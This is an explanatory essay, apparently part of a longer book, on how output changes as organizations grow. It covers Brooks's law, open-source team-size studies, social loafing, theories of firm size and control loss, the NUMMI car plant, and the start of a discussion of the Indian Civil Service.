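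The example becomes less favourable to Brooks if the manager thinks the whole job was underestimated by half. Then 18 person-months remain after the second month, and finishing on time would take nine people. Brooks left the effect of adding six people as an exercise, but had no doubt that the enlarged team would finish later than the original three. If one programmer trains all six for a month, 16 person-months remain at the end of month 3, and nine people can finish them in about 1.8 months. The original three would finish at the end of month 8. To finish later than that, the nine would have to lose more than 9 × 5 − 16 = 29 person-months to reorganization and communication, which exceeds the corrected estimate for the entire job.

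Brooks could reply that the nine might not all find useful work, because the number of independent pieces in a job limits how many people can work on it. That is fair, but then whether the law holds depends on the job. In later computer simulations of whole software projects by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always delay it further, and adding them early in the schedule was safer. Likewise, in the table above, the larger team finishes sooner but uses 18 person-months instead of 15.

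Brooks recommended setting a new schedule with plenty of time or deliberately cutting the job. Otherwise, he warned, the team would quietly cut it anyway through hasty design and incomplete testing. He thought the greatest danger was that the manager would add still more people at the end of the third month, when the project looks worse than ever because the newcomers have produced nothing yet.

### The surgical team

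The time that large teams spend on communication is an argument for using a small team of excellent programmers. Brooks cited a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant of experienced programmers, in which the best were on average about ten times as productive as the worst. The study found no link between performance and years of experience, although Brooks doubted that this was true everywhere.

But Brooks thought a small team would be too slow for a very large system. He imagined ten programmers building OS/360. He guessed, generously, that each was seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, and that working in a small team made them seven times as productive again. They would still need 5,000 person-years / (10 × 7 × 7) ≈ 10 years, and by then the product might be obsolete.

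Brooks's remedy was an idea from Harlan Mills, who proposed organizing programmers like a surgical team. One person, the "surgeon", designs the program, writes all the code, tests it and writes the documentation. A "copilot" knows all the code, discusses the design and can take over if necessary. The other eight members save the surgeon's time:

- an administrator handles money, staff and office space
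- an editor improves the surgeon's documentation
- two secretaries work for the administrator and the editor
- a clerk keeps the program's records
- a toolsmith builds the software tools the surgeon wants
- a tester devises tests for the program
- a "language lawyer" knows the fine points of the programming language.

In an ordinary pair, each programmer owns half the work, and the two must negotiate how the halves fit together. In Mills's team, one person settles every disagreement about the design, and most members need to talk to only one or two others. Ten people could have 45 working relationships, but if everyone except the leader reports to one other person, only nine are essential.

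Mills's idea would let a talented person get much more done, but it would not replace the talent. A team with a mediocre surgeon would presumably produce a mediocre program, however good its clerk and toolsmith were. The supporting staff give the surgeon time and some specialist knowledge, much as other people's farming gave Einstein time for physics.

Brooks knew of only one small trial of the surgical team, which he said had gone phenomenally well. For large systems he suggested combining many such teams, so that a project of 200 people would have to coordinate only 20 surgeons. This would reduce the number of pairs who might need to communicate from 19,900 to 190. The project would also need a chief architect to keep the design consistent. Brooks considered consistency the most important quality of a system, and the 150 people who wrote the OS/360 specifications had failed to achieve it.

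### Limits of the law

The count of pairs is an upper limit, because in a well-run organization most people never need to coordinate with most others. Suppose 50 people work in five teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams. Each team has 45 pairs and the five leaders form another 10, for a total of 5 × 45 + 10 = 235, compared with 1,225 if everyone talked to everyone. Brooks wrote that the purpose of organization is to reduce the communication a project needs, by dividing the work and letting people specialize.

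Brooks also thought that a chart of who reports to whom was a barely adequate picture of who needs to talk to whom, which is why companies set up committees and task forces. Later studies of large firms found that layers of management have drawbacks of their own, but without them the OS/360 project could hardly have employed a thousand people.

Clear interfaces can also reduce how much programmers need to communicate. An interface is an agreed description of how one part of a program interacts with another. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed that programmers should see the interfaces of other people's parts but not the details inside them. Brooks agreed that precise interfaces were good design, but he thought that relying on them to be perfect would lead to disaster, since programmers who see each other's work can catch mistakes. Secrecy on the Manhattan Project involved much the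 same trade-off.

The law also concerns only people who join a project that is already late, so it does not imply that a project that starts with 100 people will finish later than one that starts with ten. Brooks did think a project could grow too fast. His notes to the book, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can increase its staff by about 30 per cent a year. Vyssotsky thought faster growth strains the informal contacts that people rely on. At 30 per cent a year, a team of 100 would take almost nine years to reach 1,000.

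The Manhattan Project grew far faster than that and still succeeded, but its new construction workers mostly knew their jobs already. A new programmer on OS/360 had to learn how thousands of unfinished pieces were supposed to fit together. Brooks's law should therefore apply most strongly where newcomers need a lot of knowledge that only current members have.

### The open-source dispute

Brooks argued mostly from his own experience and from hypothetical examples. Open-source software offers much more evidence, because its projects keep public records of who changed what and when. Researchers have used these records to study whether programmers become less productive as their group grows, and have reached opposite conclusions.

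Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day period in a project's history, they counted the active contributors and the commits, which are saved batches of changes. They fitted R ∝ c^β, where R is the number of commits and c is the number of active contributors. If β is 1, commits grow in proportion to active contributors. The average β was about 4/3, so doubling the number of active contributors multiplied commits by 2^(4/3) ≈ 2.5. For the Apache web server, β was about 1.5.

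They offered two explanations. One is that contributions prompt other contributions, for example when one person's change contains an error that somebody else fixes. The other is that a few people contribute far more than everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The second explanation involves no benefit from working together.

The gain occurred mostly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers in total, and Sornette and colleagues suspected that coordination costs wiped it out in larger ones. They acknowledged that their sample consisted of successful projects.

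Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) reached the opposite conclusion from 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers. They measured output by the number of characters changed rather than the number of commits, because commits vary enormously in size. They found that output per member fell as teams grew, even when they excluded people who had contributed only once.

A larger study, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), examined 201 projects on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. Three of its four researchers had worked on the 2016 paper, so the study was not an independent check. Most GitHub projects are tiny, so to include enough large ones, the researchers sorted projects into ten size bands and sampled from each. The teams ranged from 2 to 1,711 people. On all eight measures of output, larger teams produced less per member.

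| Study | Output measured by | Who counts as a member | Total output when the team doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | commits | people active in the same 5 days | about 2.5 times |
| Scholtes and colleagues | characters changed | people active within about 42 weeks | less than double |
| Gote and colleagues | eight measures, including commits | people active within 42 weeks | about 1.6 to 1.7 times |

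The last figure comes from the simplest model in Gote and colleagues, in which output per member falls by 13 to 21 per cent each time a team doubles in size. They also report a fall of 22 to 30 per cent when they compare teams of different sizes whose programmers each edit the code of the same number of colleagues. That number usually rises as a small team grows, so the 13 to 21 per cent range is the better guide to what happens in practice.

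Counting commits rather than characters cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Gote and colleagues found a decline even when they counted commits. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette pointed instead to different definitions of group size and different measurement periods.

A hypothetical project shows how much these matter. It has ten members all year. In a quiet week, two of them are active and make two commits each, for a total of 4. In the week before a release, eight are active and make four commits each, for a total of 32. Four times as many active people have produced eight times as much, which gives a β of 1.5. But the project's membership hasn't changed. More members were active that week, and each did more. Counting members over 42 weeks avoids this problem because the count is ten throughout.

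The longer period therefore seems better for studying what happens when an organization takes on more people. The five-day figures reflect bursts of activity, which may well involve people prompting each other to contribute.

The choice of projects also matters. Gote and colleagues found that programmers who edited more colleagues' code tended to be more productive, and that they did more of this as teams grew to about 50. In a sample of mostly small projects, this could make output per member seem to rise with team size, even though larger teams did worse at any given level of collaboration. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), a review of biases in both lines of research, cites work by Murić and colleagues on projects with fewer than 20 contributors, where output per member did rise with size. The review also reports higher productivity where a few developers did most of the work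 and took in occasional contributions from the rest, somewhat like Mills's surgical team.

None of this proves that size causes the decline. Popular projects attract more people, and they may also be older, more complicated and harder to change. In the simplest models of Gote and colleagues, team size explained less than 15 per cent of the variation in output per member. But there is some direct evidence that coordination matters. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), by Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer, found that developers were considerably less productive when they edited other people's code than when they edited their own.

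Even the pessimistic results are milder than Brooks's law, because total output kept growing as teams grew. Suppose output per member falls by about 19 per cent with each doubling of team size, a typical figure from the simplest models. A team of 1,000 would then produce about 117 times as much as one person. Each member would be only 12 per cent as productive as someone working alone, but the team would still produce far more than any small team. Changed code is also an imperfect measure of progress. The 150 people who wrote the OS/360 specifications presumably produced many pages, but a page count would not show how much progress they made.

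### Ringelmann's rope

The decline in output per member is called the Ringelmann effect, after the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann. In work published in 1913, he measured how hard people pulled on a rope alone and in groups, and found that each person's contribution fell roughly linearly as the group grew. The simple model of communication above also predicts a linear decline, since each extra colleague reduces everyone's output by the same amount.

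People pulling a rope hardly need to talk, so the cause must be something other than communication. Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, because people do not all pull at the same moment. But they might also have pulled less hard in a group. Measuring the group's total pull cannot separate these two explanations.

In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues separated reduced effort from poor coordination by having people pull alone while believing they were part of a group. The supposed teammates stood behind and only pretended to pull, so there was nobody to coordinate with. People still pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone, so some of the loss came from reduced effort. In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins used a similar method with people who shouted and clapped. Real groups lost more than imaginary ones, so poor coordination and reduced effort both played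 a part. The researchers called the loss of effort "social loafing". Later experiments found much less of it when people believed that others could tell how much each of them had contributed.

Open-source projects publish each programmer's contributions under a name, which should discourage loafing, so the decline there probably owes more to coordination. The cause is harder to determine inside a company like IBM, and Brooks hardly considered loafing as a reason for the delay. Researchers have since looked for both kinds of loss in teams of AI agents. Managers can reduce loafing by recording what each person does, but that would not have helped the 150 people writing the OS/360 specifications, because too many of them were making decisions.

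## Large firms and the NUMMI car plant

The programmers on OS/360 probably each got less done because so many people were working on the same program. In a factory, by contrast, each worker may produce far more than they would alone. Economists have tried to explain both effects, and why some companies grow to hundreds of thousands of employees while others stay small.

### The pin workshop

Adam Smith gave the classic example in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He described a workshop where ten people made pins. One drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that if they had worked separately and without training in the trade, none of them could have made 20 pins a day, and perhaps not even one.

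The multiplier for Smith's workshop is therefore at least 48,000 / 20 = 2,400, and the efficiency is at least 2,400 / 10 = 240, compared with less than 1 for most offices and programming teams. If a lone worker made only one pin a day, the multiplier would be 48,000.

Part of this gain comes from the choice of comparison. The ten people in the workshop knew their jobs, while Smith's lone worker had never learned to make pins. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a trained pin-maker with the same tools could make 480 pins a day alone. The multiplier would then be 100 and the efficiency 10. That is still remarkable, but most of the original multiplier of 2,400 would be due to training.

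Smith gave three reasons for the gain. People get quicker at a task they repeat all day, they waste no time switching between tasks, and they are more likely to think of a machine for a job that has their whole attention. A lone worker could get some of these benefits by drawing wire all Monday and cutting it all Tuesday, but would still have to learn all eighteen operations.

The workshop makes up for its members' lack of knowledge by giving each of them a job that requires very little. The women who ran the calutrons at Oak Ridge had narrow jobs for a similar reason. The gain also runs out quickly, because once each operation has its own worker, a bigger workshop can only add more people doing the same things. A workshop of 10,000 would probably be no more efficient than one of twenty. Smith's argument therefore explains why ten people should work together, but not why a company should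 have 100,000 employees.

### Why firms exist and where they stop

The ten pin-makers could have worked for themselves, with the person who drew the wire selling it to the person who straightened it, who then sold it to the person who cut it. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why people form companies when they could trade with each other like this. He answered that trading has costs. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts, and eighteen separate sales for every batch of pins would take up much of the day.

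An employment contract avoids most of this bargaining. The worker agrees to follow the employer's directions, within limits, for an agreed payment. The employer can then move the worker from cutting wire to packing pins without negotiating a new contract.

Coase also asked why one enormous company does not produce everything. He argued that organizing work inside a firm has its own costs, which rise as the firm grows because managers have more to oversee and make worse decisions about who should do what. A firm should therefore grow until handling one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. A car company that can buy seats for $500 each and spends $20 a seat on dealing with the supplier should make its own only if they would cost less than $520 each, including the extra management.

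According to Williamson's *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988), Coase wryly called this insight a tautology, "a proposition that is clearly right". Any firm's size fits the theory if nobody measures the costs separately. To say anything about how large a firm can usefully become, economists needed to explain what managers do for the people below them and why management gets worse with size.

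### Passing hard problems upward

Part of a manager's job is to handle problems that subordinates can't solve. Garicano (2000) modeled this in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. In the model, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists, who handle rarer and harder ones. Garicano showed that this arrangement is natural when it is hard to match each problem with someone who knows the answer.

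Suppose anyone working alone can handle ten problems a day. Ordinary workers can solve nine of their ten and pass the other to an expert, who solves it in 15 minutes. In an eight-hour day, the expert can solve 32 such problems and so support 32 workers. These 33 people solve 320 problems a day, which is 97 per cent of the 330 that 33 experts would solve working alone.

This result depends heavily on how long each request for help takes. If the expert needed an hour for each problem, one expert could support only eight workers. Better training would let each expert support more workers, and twice as many if they passed up only one problem in twenty. The firm has to weigh the cost of training everyone more against the cost of the expert's time.

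Garicano's hierarchy spreads scarce talent further than Mills's surgical team because its experts work only on problems that other workers could not solve, whereas Mills's surgeon does all the difficult work on one program. But a problem that the firm's most expert person cannot solve stays unsolved, however many workers the firm has.

### What each layer loses

With more layers of managers, information also has to pass through more people. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that this is what limits how large a firm can grow. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a picture along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl turned into a recognizable cat. Bartlett noted that people in such chains were often satisfied that they had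 passed on everything important.

A large company depends on similar chains. Reports lose detail on the way up, and the person at the top has to give less detailed instructions to more people. Williamson called the combined effect control loss, meaning the part of a leader's intention that is lost at each layer of the hierarchy. He expected it to happen even if everyone shared the leader's aims, and to be worse if they did not.

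His model uses only three quantities. Each manager supervises s people (the span of control). The firm has n levels, including the person at the top and the production workers. Each person carries out a fraction a, between 0 and 1, of what their immediate superior intends.

There is one person at the top level, s people at the next, s² at the one after that, and so on down to s^(n−1) production workers. An instruction from the top crosses n − 1 links before it reaches them, and a fraction a of it survives each link, so a^(n−1) survives the whole journey. If only the work that serves the leader's intentions counts, then

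output ∝ s^(n−1) × a^(n−1) = (a × s)^(n−1).

A firm with a span of 7, seven levels and a = 0.9 has 7^6 = 117,649 production workers, and 0.9^6 ≈ 53 per cent of the leader's intention reaches them. They therefore produce as much as about 62,500 workers would without any loss. The firm also needs 19,608 managers, and counting them lowers the efficiency to about 62,500 / 137,257 ≈ 0.46.

Total output grows with every added level, even though nearly half is lost. An eighth level would multiply the number of production workers by 7, to 823,543, and output by 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, to about 394,000. Adding a level would reduce output only if a × s were less than 1. With a span of 7, that would mean people carried out less than a seventh of what their superiors wanted.

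Output per production worker in this example also falls more slowly than output per open-source programmer, by about 4 per cent each time the number of workers doubles, against 13 to 21 per cent in the study by Gote and colleagues. To produce a fall of 19 per cent, a would have to be about 0.55 instead of 0.9. The comparison is rough because the 0.9 was not measured in a real firm, but it suggests that passing instructions down a hierarchy may reduce output per person much less than having many people change the same code.

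In Williamson's model, cost limits a firm's size. He assumed that managers at each level earn b times as much as the people just below them. If a production worker's wage is w, the total wage bill is roughly w × s^n / (s − b). That is w × s / (s − b) for each of the s^(n−1) production workers, however many levels the firm has. But output per production worker falls by a factor of a with each new level, so at some point the extra output is worth less than the extra wages.

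The table below applies this to the same firm. It assumes that b is 1.5 and that a full worker's output, minus the cost of materials, is worth 2.5 times a production worker's wage. Both numbers are invented. The last three columns are in multiples of that wage.

| Levels | Production workers | Output, in full workers | Value of output | Wages | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,401 | 1,575 | 3,938 | 3,054 | 884 |
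| 6 | 16,807 | 9,924 | 24,811 | 21,389 | 3,422 |
| 7 | 117,649 | 62,524 | 156,309 | 149,732 | 6,577 |
| 8 | 823,543 | 393,898 | 984,745 | 1,048,141 | −63,396 |

This firm makes the most money with seven levels. With eight, it would produce over six times as much but lose money on it. An organization that cared more about output than profit, such as a government at war, might add the eighth level anyway.

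The model is much better at explaining why a limit exists than at predicting where it lies. If a were 0.95 in this example, the most profitable firm would have thirteen levels and almost 14 billion production workers, more than the world's population. Other limits would apply first. Williamson assumed, for instance, that the price stays the same however much the firm sells. But the example shows how sensitive the result is to the accuracy of communication. If instructions passed between levels with fewer errors, much larger organizations could be worthwhile.

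A firm might also reduce its losses by having fewer levels, but its managers would then have less time for each subordinate. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) describe this trade-off in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. A hundred workers need three levels with a span of ten and four with a span of five. If a is 0.9 in both cases, 81 per cent of the leader's intention survives with three levels and 73 per cent with four. But if the extra time managers spend with each subordinate under the smaller span raised a to 0.95, the firm with four levels would keep 86 per cent, more than the firm with three.

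### Objections to the model

Some economists have denied that errors must build up in this way. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller (1980) argued that errors add up only linearly along the chain, and that with effective monitoring a firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because it would mean a copy could be more faithful than the original. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz (1978) argued that if workers cannot tell when they are being checked, the number of levels does not limit the firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this requires strong extra assumptions and cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation.

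Monitoring cannot make a copy better than the original, but a firm does not have to rely on one chain of copies. A chief executive can write to every employee directly or visit the factory floor. If a message reaches a worker by two independent routes, and each garbles it one time in ten, both versions will be wrong only one time in a hundred. When the two versions disagree, the worker can ask which is right. Multiplying by *a* at every level therefore describes a firm that makes no effort to check its messages, and real firms probably do better.

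Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn were more pessimistic than Williamson. They concluded from a simulation that every organization will eventually become uncontrollable. In the simulation, a boss and a perfectly honest worker repeatedly exchange slightly garbled information. The boss uses what she has heard to decide what to ask next, so one error can lead to another. In eight of ten runs, her control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds, and it collapsed in the other two when they were run for longer.

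The simulation is weak evidence for this. In its first version, the quality of the worker's answers depended linearly on the quality of the boss's questions, and no collapse occurred. The modellers thought this unrealistic and raised the effect to the power of 1.2, citing experiments in which people distorted a message more when it made less sense to them. The collapse appeared only after that change. The modellers acknowledge that the model proves nothing, and in real firms a boss who has lost touch can also find this out from customers and accounts.

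### How large firms do in practice

If control loss were severe, large firms should be noticeably less efficient than medium-sized ones. According to Pollock's notes, *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (2005), the economists F. M. Scherer and David Ross found considerable evidence that efficiency is similar over a wide range of firm sizes. They also tentatively concluded that American manufacturing was more concentrated in a few companies than economies of scale required. Some firms may therefore have grown for other reasons, such as gaining power over prices.

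Flat costs could mean that control loss is small, or that the savings from bulk buying and specialized machines roughly cancel it. The evidence also comes from firms that survived, so it may leave out the ones that grew too large and failed.

Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, noted that at the time of his research no business in the United States had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. He thought it common sense that firm size must have limits, but did not consider that proof. Walmart has since passed the first of those figures and now has over two million employees worldwide. A chain of shops may be easier to enlarge than most businesses, since one store needs little from the next, so Walmart's size is weak evidence of how many people could design an aircraft together.

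Firms of the same size can also perform very differently. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and Britain, and scored how each firm monitored its work, set targets and rewarded its staff. Firms with higher scores tended to be more productive and profitable, and were more likely to survive. This does not prove that the practices caused the success, because a profitable firm can afford better managers.

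*Does Management Matter?* (2013) provides stronger evidence from an experiment in which Bloom and other colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly selected Indian textile plants. Productivity in those plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the others. The owners had missed these gains for years, mainly because they did not know about the recommended practices or did not believe they would help. Researchers more rarely see a whole plant change its management and keep most of its workers, but this happened at a car plant in California.

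### A closed plant reopens

General Motors (GM) opened a car assembly plant in Fremont, California, in 1963. According to *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992), the plant's productivity and quality were among the worst in the company. About a quarter of its workers were absent on a typical day. When GM closed it in 1982, laying off 5,700 people, the union had over 700 unresolved complaints against management.

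Toyota and GM then formed a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI) to reopen the plant. Toyota designed the car and ran the factory, and GM sold it as the Chevrolet Nova, a renamed Toyota Corolla. NUMMI started hiring in May 1984 and built its first Nova that December. Over 20 months it hired about 2,200 production workers, 85 per cent of them from the old plant. They included the entire leadership of the union, which Toyota's managers had heard was among the most militant in the country.

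About 1,900 of NUMMI's 2,200 workers, or 85 per cent, were people GM had laid off, so the plant is often described as having the same workers under new management. That is true of most of NUMMI's workforce, but those 1,900 were only a third of the people GM had laid off.

In 1986 John Krafcik, who had worked at NUMMI as a quality engineer, compared it with the old Fremont plant, GM's Framingham plant in Massachusetts, and Takaoka, the Japanese plant on which Toyota had modelled NUMMI. He corrected the hours for differences such as the size of the car, the number of welds and the amount of automation. The figures below are from Adler's summary, and Fremont's productivity figures are for 1978.

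| | GM Framingham | GM Fremont | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per car, uncorrected | 40.7 | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours per car, corrected | 30.8 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Reliability score (higher is better) | 2.1–3.0 | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Square feet of floor per car per year | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Adler's table gives 48.5 as the corrected total for Fremont. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the hours for production workers (24.2) and salaried staff (4.9) add up to 29.1.

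NUMMI took less than half as long as the old Fremont plant to build a car, a gap of 22.3 hours. More than half of that gap came from differences in the cars, the equipment and the time allowed for breaks. Correcting for these leaves a gap of 9.5 hours, about a third of the old plant's corrected time. To build the same number of cars, the old plant would have needed about 50% more people.

The reliability scores come from ratings in the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which do not count defects. The market research firm J.D. Power asked owners how many problems they had in the first 90 days. Owners of cars built at NUMMI reported 117 problems per 100 vehicles in 1989, when the average for all cars sold in the United States was 151. The figure rose to 145 in 1990, slightly worse than the average, after NUMMI introduced a new model with parts from several new suppliers. In 1991 it was back at 117,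 against an average of 140.

Krafcik's comparison started a much larger study. Within eighteen months he had data on 38 plants, according to MacDuffie and Pil (2012). The international team eventually surveyed about ninety, as Roos, Jones and Womack report in *The Machine That Changed the World*. Comparing four plants could show that a big difference was possible, but larger samples were needed to tell whether Toyota's methods generally went with better results.

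### What changed inside

NUMMI divided its workers into about 350 teams of five to seven people, each with a team leader who filled in for absent members, trained new ones and helped anyone who fell behind. It had one job classification for production workers, down from over 80 in the old plant's contract. Everyone earned almost the same, and team leaders received only 40 cents an hour more than their teams.

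The work was more regimented than before. Cars left the line every minute or so, and each job had a set sequence of movements that everyone doing it had to follow to the second. The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers to design the jobs. NUMMI had none, so the teams designed the jobs themselves and had to agree on one method with the other shift. By 1991, over 85 per cent of workers were also taking part in a programme for suggesting improvements.

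Garicano's model helps explain why this might work. An engineer who designs someone else's job must learn much that the worker already knows. If workers can learn enough about improving methods, most problems don't have to go up the hierarchy.

NUMMI also changed how workers dealt with faults. At the old plant, the most important rule was never to stop the assembly line, according to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*. Inspectors looked for faults afterwards, and 12 per cent of the floor space went to repairing them. NUMMI required workers to stop the line if they found a quality problem, and used 7 per cent of its space for repairs. In Williamson's terms, the old plant was losing information at the bottom of the hierarchy, since a worker who noticed a fault had little reason to report it. At NUMMI, stopping the line gave managers a signal that was hard to misunderstand.

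Workers will not suggest ways to save labour if they expect to lose their jobs as a result, so NUMMI promised not to lay anyone off unless its survival was in danger. In 1987, poor sales left NUMMI with 264 more workers than it needed. Instead of laying them off, it put a hundred of them to work on a new model and other improvements, and used the rest of the surplus to free everyone in turn for 128 hours of training.

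Not everyone thought very short, fixed jobs were the best way to build cars. At Volvo's plant in Uddevalla, Sweden, small teams working in parallel each built complete cars, and each work cycle took between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Paul Adler and Robert Cole compared Uddevalla with NUMMI in *Designed for Learning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. A reply in the same journal's *Point/Counterpoint* objected that they had misunderstood how the Swedish plant worked and had counted eight assembly teams when it had eight in each of its six workshops. The dispute was about which way of organizing work was better, but Uddevalla shows that a plant can assemble cars without dividing the work as finely as Smith's pin-makers did.

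### Other explanations

Fear of unemployment may explain some of the improvement. Adler cites state data showing that 40 per cent of the workers who lost their jobs at Fremont were still out of work at the end of 1983, and those who found work in other industries took pay cuts averaging about 40 per cent. One NUMMI worker told Adler that he thought every day about the plant closing. The union's bargaining chairman, George Nano, agreed that the closure had made people more receptive. But he pointed out that many other plants had closed and laid people off without improving as NUMMI had, because their management stayed the same.

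NUMMI might also have chosen the best of the old workers, since every applicant went through three days of tests, interviews and simulated production. But only about 800 of the 3,200 applicants failed, according to Adler, and the union helped decide who got in. NUMMI even hired some well-known militants. The workers who never applied probably had better alternatives on average, so NUMMI may have missed some of the most employable people.

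The car's design is harder to rule out as an explanation. When car companies ranked their competitors' products by how easy they were to build, they put Toyota first and GM tenth. The Corolla was also already in production in Japan, so Toyota had fixed most of its early problems. Krafcik's corrections adjust for the car's size and number of welds, but may miss other features that make a car easy to build.

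Adler argued that the car's design could not be the whole explanation, because NUMMI came so close to Takaoka. This does not follow, since both plants were building much the same car. NUMMI's result does show that American workers about ten years older than Takaoka's could almost match them. To separate the effect of the design from that of the management, someone would have had to build the Corolla in an ordinary GM plant, or a GM car at NUMMI.

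Machinery is a less likely explanation. NUMMI had 170 robots, but GM's senior manager there, Mark Hogan, estimated that it was 10 to 20 per cent less automated than a typical GM plant building compact cars.

These confounders make it unwise to attribute all 9.5 hours to management. But fear alone would probably not have kept absenteeism near 3 per cent for seven years, and the selection was not strict enough to turn one of GM's worst workforces into one of its best. A large part of the gain must have come from how the plant organized its people. Despite the plant's efficiency, the Nova sold poorly, NUMMI used only 58.6 per cent of its capacity in 1988, and it had not broken even by 1991.

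### Why GM was slow to copy it

GM was slow to apply NUMMI's methods at its other plants, even though it owned half of NUMMI and could see exactly how it worked. Two decades later, those plants were still behind Toyota's. In 2005, GM needed 33.19 hours of labour per vehicle and Toyota's North American plants needed 29.4, according to Assembly Magazine. These figures cover more of the manufacturing process than Krafcik's, so the two sets are not comparable. GM had cut its hours per vehicle by 31.3 per cent since 1997, which implies that it had needed about 48 then, thirteen years after NUMMI opened.

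One possible reason is that learning Toyota's methods was not GM's main aim. Adler lists it as one of the company's objectives, but a trainer who prepared NUMMI's American employees for the Toyota system recalls in a Lean Enterprise Institute article that GM mainly wanted to make a small car profitably and put an idle plant back to work.

There were also few people to carry the lessons back to GM, which had hundreds of thousands of employees. GM sent 16 managers to NUMMI for about three years each, and its agreement with American competition regulators limited how many it could have there. Most other GM staff saw NUMMI on short tours or read about it in materials from a liaison office. By contrast, to teach its methods to this single plant, Toyota had sent 30 to 35 managers and coordinators to California for three to five years, supported by 30 to 60 trainers at a time on three-month visits.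 It also flew 450 group and team leaders to Japan for three weeks of training at Takaoka.

Toyota needed so many trainers because much of what it taught was tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often cannot. A visitor could photograph a team's work chart in a minute but could not learn that quickly how a team leader persuades six people to revise it. Even the American managers who worked at NUMMI every day found such skills hard to learn. NUMMI's president, Kan Higashi, said it took almost a year to translate Toyota's way of making decisions by consensus into something they could use. Hogan, who came from GM, admitted that he had trouble telling when he was supposed to help reach a consensus and when to just agree.

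The parts of the system also depended on each other. Workers were willing to suggest ways to save labour because they trusted the promise of no layoffs, and stopping the line made sense only if managers responded by fixing the problem. A GM plant that copied the teams but kept its old attitude to stopping the line would have gained little from the teams.

Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026) describes an internal summary from the plant's third year, when some of GM's leaders had realized that its success came mostly from what managers believed and very little from particular tools. But their understanding did not convince the rest of the company. Around 2004, the blog's author met GM people working at NUMMI itself who still played down how special Toyota was, which he attributed to pride.

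Toyota was much better at repeating the result. Some of the trainers who had spent three months at NUMMI went on to Toyota's new plants in Ontario and Kentucky, taking with them what they had learned about American workers.

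## State bureaucracies in British India, China and Russia

The Indian Civil Service (ICS), the senior administrative service of British India from 1858 to 1947, had about a thousand members at the top of a government that ruled more than 300 million people. By comparison, Toyota sent more than 30 managers and coordinators to California to teach its methods to one car plant. If each ICS officer really governed 300,000 people, the ICS would be one of the most powerful small groups in history.

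A bureaucracy can give a few people this kind of influence because others carry out their decisions and tell them what is happening. Their influence therefore depends on whether those others cooperate and tell the truth.

### The people beneath the thousand

The ratio of one officer to 300,000 people leaves out nearly everyone who did the work of government. The police alone numbered 310,000 in 1920, about 310 for every ICS officer. Most were Indian, but Indians held only 77 of the 743 senior police posts in 1924. Indian clerks, deputy collectors and village accountants kept the land records and collected taxes. The army, whose soldiers were also mostly Indian, backed up the police. Village headmen and watchmen reported crimes, and landlords in some provinces paid part of the rents they collected to the government as tax. Indian princes ruled large areas under British supervision.

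The ICS and the police alone had about one official for every 965 people. Adding the soldiers, clerks and village officers would lower that figure. The chain of command need not have been long either. If each person supervised seven others, as in the earlier example of control loss in a large firm, three layers below the thousand officers would have been enough to direct 343,000 people.

The government also tried to do much less than a modern state does. It collected taxes, kept order, ran courts and built railways and canals, but it provided little schooling or health care, and villages settled many of their own disputes. An organization can administer a huge population with few staff if it does little for most people and asks little of them.

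### Records, law and rotation

British India had about 250 districts, averaging about 1.2 million people each. A collector ran each district and was responsible for taxes and public order. The Indian Civil Service had about four officers for every district, but fewer were available to run the districts because some served as judges or worked in the provincial and central governments.

Written records and laws let these officers run places they barely knew. Surveyors had mapped the fields and noted who owed tax on them, and each collector left files for the next. An officer who had arrived a month earlier could look up a disputed field without relying on the two people quarrelling over it. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 set out the same offences and punishments for courts throughout British India, so magistrates could decide similar cases alike without asking their superiors.

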